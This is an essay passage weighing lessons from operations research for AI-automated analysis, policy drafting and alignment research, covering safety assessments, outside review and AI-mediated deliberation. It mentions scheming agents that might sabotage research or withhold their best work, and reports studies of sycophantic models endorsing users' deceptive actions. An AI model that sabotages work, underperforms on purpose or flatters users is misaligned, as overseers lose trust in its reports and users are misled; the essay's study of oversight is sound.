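Carlsmith accepts many of the difficulties that Bowkis and colleagues raise. He notes that people often trust a colleague's work partly because they have good evidence that the colleague is trying to get it right, and that such evidence is harder to obtain about an AI system. Scheming agents could sabotage their research or hold back their best work. He also accepts that a safety case is at least partly conceptual, because someone must combine many kinds of evidence into a judgement of risk.

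That last concession narrows the disagreement. Carlsmith is most optimistic about individual studies, while the Institute's argument is strongest about combining them. Agents could produce thousands of sound experiments, as he expects, and people could still draw an overconfident conclusion from them all. Experiments could partly settle whether better evaluation methods would prevent this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends and checking whether they reach the right conclusions, and also testing how well agents predict events whose outcomes are correlated. Agents could help run both tests, which is the kind of work Carlsmith wants them to do first. But the tests can only use questions whose answers someone already knows, so good results would support trust in the agents' judgement of a new model without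 proving it right.

Carlsmith's argument about time also depends on how fast companies choose to go. If they slowed down, people could do more of the checking themselves. He calls restraint extremely important but doubts the world will manage a long pause, so he wants automation as well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits on capability and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight.

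On the present evidence, using agents to search for fixes to known, measurable failures is well justified, provided that people keep some tests hidden from the agents. Using agents to test oversight methods also seems worthwhile. Neither Anthropic experiment supports letting agents draw the overall conclusions from the evidence.

### Who can reject a safety assessment

The client for most of this research is the company that built the model, because it pays for the work and decides whether to release the model. The stakeholders include the company's staff and customers, and nearly everyone else if Bowkis and colleagues are right that a mistake could be catastrophic.

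AI companies and the public both want a model to be safe, but they may disagree about how safe is safe enough. Suppose an assessment correctly puts the chance that a model is scheming at 1 per cent. A company that expects a competitor to release a similar model next month may accept that risk, while a person who will never use the model but would suffer if it caused a disaster may not. More alignment research could improve the estimate or reduce the risk, but it can't determine who should decide whether to accept it.

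A company's leaders can reject an assessment and hold a model back. Its researchers can object, but their influence depends on the leaders, and fewer of them will know the evidence first-hand as agents do more of the work. Outside reviewers can criticise the reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* questioned Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, and said the report's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so outside criticism can change what a company publishes.

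Outsiders have a harder time checking the reviewers' conclusions. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern, and METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on that evidence. But a reader who doubts the conclusions has to trust METR, and METR could not have blocked a release.

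People outside the company have even less information. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that outsiders' knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would be a considerable improvement. Pachocki's proposed limits could help too, but if each company judges for itself whether it has reached a milestone, the client still decides whether the assessment is good enough.

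An outside body would be in a stronger position if it could see the unredacted evidence in confidence and delay a release while it investigated. In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The outside body could similarly hide some of its tests from both the agents and the company, so that neither could prepare for them.

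## How far the analogy holds

A fire department, a federal agency and an AI company hand very different work to machines, so the history of operations research may teach them different things. The argument for learning from it has five premises:

1. Technocratic OR lost standing in consequential decisions.
2. A main cause was that analysts formulated problems away from the people with a stake in them.
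3. Restoring contact with those people helps.
4. AI systems that analyse decisions, draft policy or do alignment research share that cause.
5. No difference between OR and AI cancels it.

If all five are true, organisations that automate this work should expect similar trouble unless they involve stakeholders in formulating the problem.

### Lost standing and lost contact

The claim that OR lost standing is only partly true. Many companies closed their central OR groups between the 1970s and the 1990s, but the use of optimisation grew, and OR never had much of the strategic influence its founders hoped for. Standing is also a poor measure of whether decisions are good. New York's fire department was relying on analysts' models when it closed fire companies in 1974, and airlines rely on pricing models because the models make money, regardless of what passengers think of them.

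Lost contact is a weak explanation for why OR groups closed. Recession, privatisation and smaller head offices probably explain more of the closures, at least in Britain. Lost contact is a better explanation for particular decisions that failed or did harm, such as Boston's school timetable, which the district settled before most families saw what it meant for them, and Robodebt, where officials ignored objections.

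An organisation can keep using a harmful system for years, so the argument is stronger without any prediction about AI's reputation. The history supports the narrower claim that experts who choose an objective without involving the people it affects may well choose one that those people have good reason to reject.

Evidence that contact helps is also limited, because surveys of soft methods have mostly measured analysts' satisfaction. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a more telling case. In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating donated kidneys took into account patients' waiting time and the years of life they stood to gain. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people or ignored medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups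 praised it.

Patients and doctors changed the formula's goal, which nobody could have done by checking individual allocations for errors. But the process took 20 years, and praise doesn't show that the new formula saved more lives.

### Whether AI systems share the cause

Ackoff's analysts took decades to drift away from the people they served, but an AI system starts with only the information that its training and its user supply. If a fire chief asks it to save money while adding the least delay, it will get no input from the families near station B unless someone arranges it.

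Some work has no such gap. A program that checks the cross-references in a regulation doesn't need input from stakeholders, because everyone agrees on what a correct reference is. The same is true of much of the coding in alignment research. The cause of technocratic operations research's decline applies to automation only where somebody has to choose an aim, a boundary or a measure of success that others might dispute.

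Greater capability doesn't remove the problem in those cases. Alderson recalls an earlier rush to automate decisions with AI, in the 1980s. He thinks it failed because organisations could not integrate the algorithms into their work, even though the algorithms were capable enough. A more capable system will find a better plan for the chief's objective, but that objective may still be the wrong one.

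OR researchers may also be repeating their old preference for technique. EURO's *Journal of the Operational Research Society, Volume 77, Issue 7, July 2026* (2026) lists 19 papers in a special issue on generative AI. Most concern business operations such as inventory, deliveries and pricing. One is about decisions by large groups, but no title mentions soft methods or problem structuring. This resembles the pattern Ackoff criticised, though titles are a crude guide to content and a single issue proves little.

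### Decisions that nobody can shelve

A manager who disliked an OR report could ignore it. This wasted money, but it also limited the harm from a bad formulation, because a report affects nobody until someone acts on it. An automated decision may take effect before anyone can object.

Robodebt increased the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week at its peak. If it took 12 weeks to expose and stop a faulty rule, the department would by then have started about 4,600 cases at the old rate and 240,000 at the peak automated rate.

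One advantage of automation is that a computer that applies the same rule to everyone can also list everyone it affected, so an agency that admits a mistake can correct all the cases together. The agency can repay money this way, but it can't undo the loss of a burned house. Organisations can also keep the old safeguard by treating the system's output as a report that has no effect until an official signs it, though an official who signs hundreds a day provides little protection.

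### Questions for one user

Unlike an optimisation model, a language model can ask a fire chief what he forgot to mention, and it could in principle question thousands of residents too. Of the differences between the two, this is the most likely to remove the cause of operations research's decline.

*The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much questions help when a single user describes a problem badly. In its example, a production planner reports the factory's normal capacity but forgets the scheduled overtime. A correctly solved model might then recommend outsourcing orders that the factory could have filled itself.

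For the experiment, they took optimisation problems with known answers and rewrote them with errors and vague wording. One system solved between 58 and 89 per cent of the clear problems, depending on the benchmark, but only 41 to 49 per cent of the faulty versions. They then added a step that checked whether a description contained enough information to correct it and, if not, asked a simulated user questions. They estimate that this raised accuracy on the faulty descriptions from 47 to 73 per cent. The simulated user gave fewer than two replies per conversation on average. The system still failed to ask in 37 of the 323 cases where it needed to.

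This is a large gain for little effort and would prevent many ordinary mistakes. But every problem in the test had one correct version. If the chief and the residents of district B want different things, questioning the chief more carefully will only produce a more accurate version of the chief's problem. She et al. also distinguish recovering what one user intended from helping several people agree on a definition.

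### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that takes in several people's views, and named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. A typical round went as follows:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
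2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. People ranked the leading drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, and people ranked those.

In one experiment, 75 groups also had a human mediator, a randomly chosen member who received training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that participants would prefer the machine's statements to a professional's.

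Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to 4 per cent of people changing sides. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. But views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having any mediator, rather than from the AI.

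The machine gave minority opinions weight at least in proportion to their numbers. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent after the criticisms. This is encouraging for people like district B's residents, who are outnumbered by the rest of the city.

In a further test, 200 people chosen to represent the British population discussed nine issues in three weekly one-hour sessions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts before they deliberate, but this one did not, so the shift doesn't show that participants had become better informed.

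Participants had no say over the question, because the researchers had generated about 5,500 questions with a language model and vetted them. In the fire-station case, residents could have helped write a statement on whether to close station B, but they could not have made the group discuss sharing engines with the next town instead. Participants also could not talk to one another directly or change how the system picked the winning statement, and no official had to act on the result.

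Critics also dispute the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and Palomo Hernández argues that choosing a target, training data and voting rule already means taking a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández is plainly right, and the same applies to a human facilitator's choice of method. Whether Volpe is right depends on what the mediator's statement contains. Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2026 that a mediator could report what a group agrees on and what it still disputes. A council would learn more from that than from a statement vague enough for everyone to accept.

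### Real money and larger groups

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators on a decision with real consequences. Its 879 participants worked in groups of three to divide donations totalling $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, a group discussed three of the charities for five minutes. One of its two studies compared facilitators running on three different models, and the other compared two styles of AI facilitation with no AI facilitation.

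AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but people preferred it, mainly because they found it inclusive. Yet neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that participation had become more equal. The facilitators also changed some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and people reported more trust in the process under those same conditions. In a $10 million city budget, 5.5 points would be $550,000.

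The discussions were very short, the facilitators used small, fast models, and the analysis of the charities' shares was exploratory. Nobody can say which division of the money was right, so the shift doesn't prove that the facilitators did harm. It does show that participants' approval is a poor test of whether a facilitator has influenced the result. Checkland's conference delegates were also pleased with a model that three facilitators had built without them.

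Questioning thousands of people brings further difficulties, because the Habermas Machine has only handled groups of up to five. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, combining the groups' statements ten at a time, and then combining the ten results. Residents could check their own group's statement, which they could hardly do with a single summary of 1,000 opinions. But an unusual point would have to survive three rounds of summarising. If each round has an 80 per cent chance of keeping it, the point has only a 51 per cent chance of reaching the final statement (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is too low if the point is an engineer's warning that a valve fails in extreme cold.

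People also have limited time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator saves the organisers work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate in people's place. That would allow far larger discussions, but a woman whose representative had accepted the closure of her local fire station could fairly object that nobody had consulted her about it.

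*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An organiser who relies on volunteers may therefore hear too little from the people most likely to object to AI facilitation.

### Language models in soft methods

Researchers have also begun to use language models for the mapping and modelling that soft methods require. Their approaches differ mainly in where the viewpoints come from.

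Some methods use language models to draft system maps from documents. CECAN's *LLMs for systems mapping* (2025) explains how to extract pairs of causes and effects from policy papers and research reports, so that analysts can quickly draw a preliminary map of a policy system. Yearworth's *Machine learning processes relevant to the development of a Problem Structuring Platform* (2025) proposes preparing maps for online groups in a similar way, and using language models to supply general knowledge about the problem. Such a map would save a facilitator days of reading, but it would leave out people who never write reports.

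Other work starts with stakeholders' own descriptions of a problem. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (Pei, 2026) uses language models to help turn these descriptions into planning models, a job that normally takes a lot of manual work. This is closer to what Eden and Checkland intended, provided that the stakeholders can read and correct the model.

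A third approach is to have the model generate the viewpoints. *The future of SSM given generative AI* used a language model, Grok 3, to apply soft systems methodology to the war between Russia and Ukraine. The model wrote root definitions for different stakeholders, with CATWOE lists, and the author developed one of them into a conceptual model. This could be a good way to find people a group has overlooked. In the fire-station case, for instance, it might have suggested the families near station A, whom neither the chief nor the residents of B had mentioned. But those families would still need to speak for themselves, because the model may be wrong about what they want.

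Language models are also better at listing aims than at organising them. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* reports research by Simon and Siebert, who found that models struggled to produce coherent sets of objectives without overlaps. Overlaps can distort a decision. If a council weights low cost, fast response and short waits equally, delay gets two-thirds of the weight because it is counted twice. The lists improved when the researchers had the model reason step by step and revise its work after criticism, but Simon still considers human analysts essential.

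The ability to converse could remove the cause if organisations used it to let the people affected change the question, and if someone with authority had to respond. The experiments with the Habermas Machine and the charities tested only how people answer questions that others have chosen.

### Agreeing with the client too readily

Ackoff complained that analysts had lost touch with their clients. Language models may have the opposite fault, sycophancy, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate an answer more highly if it agrees with them.

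Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 leading models. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more.

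Developers have since replaced those models, and the rate may now be lower. Training can reduce sycophancy, as Anthropic's automated researchers showed on small models. But companies still have a commercial reason to tolerate some of it, because users like it.

A sycophantic analyst would be very close to the client but no closer to anyone else. If a fire chief asks for an analysis after saying that closing B is obviously right, the system may choose total delay as the objective because it favors that conclusion. Philip Morse's bomber evaluators were useful because they shared their client's aims but not the designers' optimism. A system trained to win its user's approval may not be able to keep that kind of independence.

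An organisation can test whether a user's stated preference influences a model's analysis by submitting the same case twice, once from a chief who favours closing A and once from a chief who favours closing B. If the recommendation changes in 30 of 100 such pairs, the preference is probably having an effect. Both versions need to contain the same facts, and each should be run several times because a model's answers also vary by chance.

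The test wouldn't reveal a preference that the system has regardless of who is asking, or show whether a facilitator favours one member of a group. Parisi and colleagues list sycophancy as a known risk of AI facilitators, but their main results don't separate it from other kinds of influence.

### Assumptions that nobody can list

An analyst could print out an OR model's objective, constraints and data for a critic to examine. Anyone who read the Florida school model, for example, could see its limits on racial balance and ask who had chosen them. But a trained network consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can read its assumptions from them in the same way.

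In *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future* (Issues in Science and Technology), Xiaochang Li traces this to a choice speech researchers at IBM made in the 1970s. They gave up trying to represent knowledge of language explicitly and instead looked for statistical patterns in a very large collection of text. Part of the collection was witness testimony from an antitrust case against the company, which IBM had typed onto punched cards. The method worked, and other fields adopted it. Li argues that such methods predict the results of processes they can't describe, and that they may be fundamentally unsuitable for some purposes.

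Errors in the urban models that Douglass Lee criticised were also hard to trace, so the contrast with OR is less sharp than it looks. A language model can also write an ordinary optimisation model, whose objective and constraints anyone with some training can read. A council should insist on such a model when it asks AI to analyse a closure. The council would still not know why the AI had chosen that objective or what alternatives it had passed over, but it could have someone else propose alternatives and compare the results.

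This remedy doesn't work when the network makes the decision directly, or when the network is the subject of the research. Alignment researchers need to know a model's objective, but they have no written statement of it to check.

### When distance from people helped

*The Cult of Optimization*, in The Ideas Letter, quotes George Dantzig dismissing leaders' claims to have considered all the alternatives as "so much garbage". OR is not the only precedent for replacing human judgement with calculation, because psychologists later found good evidence that calculation often does better than experts.

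In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions, such as whether a patient would recover, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas usually did at least as well. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, and clinicians in at most 16 per cent.

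Clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from an interview with the patient. Closer contact seems to have made their predictions worse, probably because a vivid impression distracted them from more reliable facts. A formula also gives the same answer whenever it gets the same information, while a tired clinician may not. The American bail judges who overrode an algorithm, mostly for the worse, fit the same pattern.

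This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for soft methods, because researchers could compare both kinds of prediction with what happened. But it concerns a later stage of a decision, after people have decided what a formula should predict and what information to give it. Robyn Dawes, who showed in 1979 that even crude formulas with equal weights work well, thought experts were good at choosing which facts to consider and bad at combining them. A formula might predict the number of calls near station B better than the fire chief could, but it can't determine whether an eight-minute wait is acceptable.

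Several features of a task help to show which precedent is the better guide:

| Feature | Clinical prediction | Operations research |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | People agree on what to predict | People dispute what to aim for |
| Feedback | Many similar cases, with results soon known | Few cases, or results that take years |
| Information | The records contain most of what matters | The people affected know important things that the records omit |
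| Reaction | The result doesn't depend much on the prediction | People change their behaviour in response |
| Mistakes | Cheap to find and correct | Hard to reverse |

Many tasks fall between the two. Robodebt had many similar cases and plenty of records, so it looked suitable for a formula. But the records omitted fortnightly earnings, which the decision depended on.

Tessler and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that people may distrust an algorithm even when it outperforms a person. So public opposition alone doesn't prove that analysts chose the wrong objective. Officials should find out what people object to. If residents doubt a forecast of fire calls, the city can check it against last year's calls. Residents who accept the forecast but still oppose the closure are disputing the objective.

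The Ideas Letter concludes that in the less calculable areas of life, a leader's judgement is better than an optimisation algorithm. The history of OR doesn't support going that far. A leader can also settle a disputed question without consulting anyone. In a dispute, a vote or a negotiation, with calculations that everyone can see, is often better.

### Analysis, policy drafting and alignment research

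In analysis, the analogy is weak for forecasting, scheduling and pricing, where people mostly agree on the aim and results arrive quickly, but strong for decisions like closing a fire station. Even there, AI has advantages over the OR of the 1960s, because it can ask the client what is missing and solve the problem under several objectives in minutes. The people affected benefit from this only if the organisation decides to involve them. Sycophancy makes the AI less likely to suggest involving them if the client would rather not.

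Policy drafting fits the analogy best. An official reviewing a finished draft may not notice a choice that changes thousands of people's rights, such as the definition of "employer" in the student-loan example. Rules can be slow to reverse, and the officials who write them often have no clear measure of success. The American comment process gives people a chance to object, which Robodebt's recipients did not have, but comments arrive after the agency has framed the problem. An agency could use AI to question affected people before it starts drafting, but the Department of Transportation planned to use it to produce drafts faster.

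The analogy is weakest for the hardest part of alignment research, which is judging whether a very capable model is scheming. Searching for fixes to known, measurable failures takes place in conditions similar to those in which formulas did well, but researchers can't safely run the test that would settle whether a model is scheming. Consulting the public wouldn't help, because the public has no better way than the researchers to find out what the model's goals are. Clinical prediction isn't a better guide here either, because its formulas came from records of past patients whose outcomes were known, and developers have no such record for models more capable than any before them.

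The history of OR does apply to two choices related to this judgement: which harms the researchers look for, and how much risk is acceptable. An AI company can get both wrong even if its experiments are sound. People outside the company have a stake in these choices, and they can say what risks they are willing to bear without understanding how a neural network works internally.
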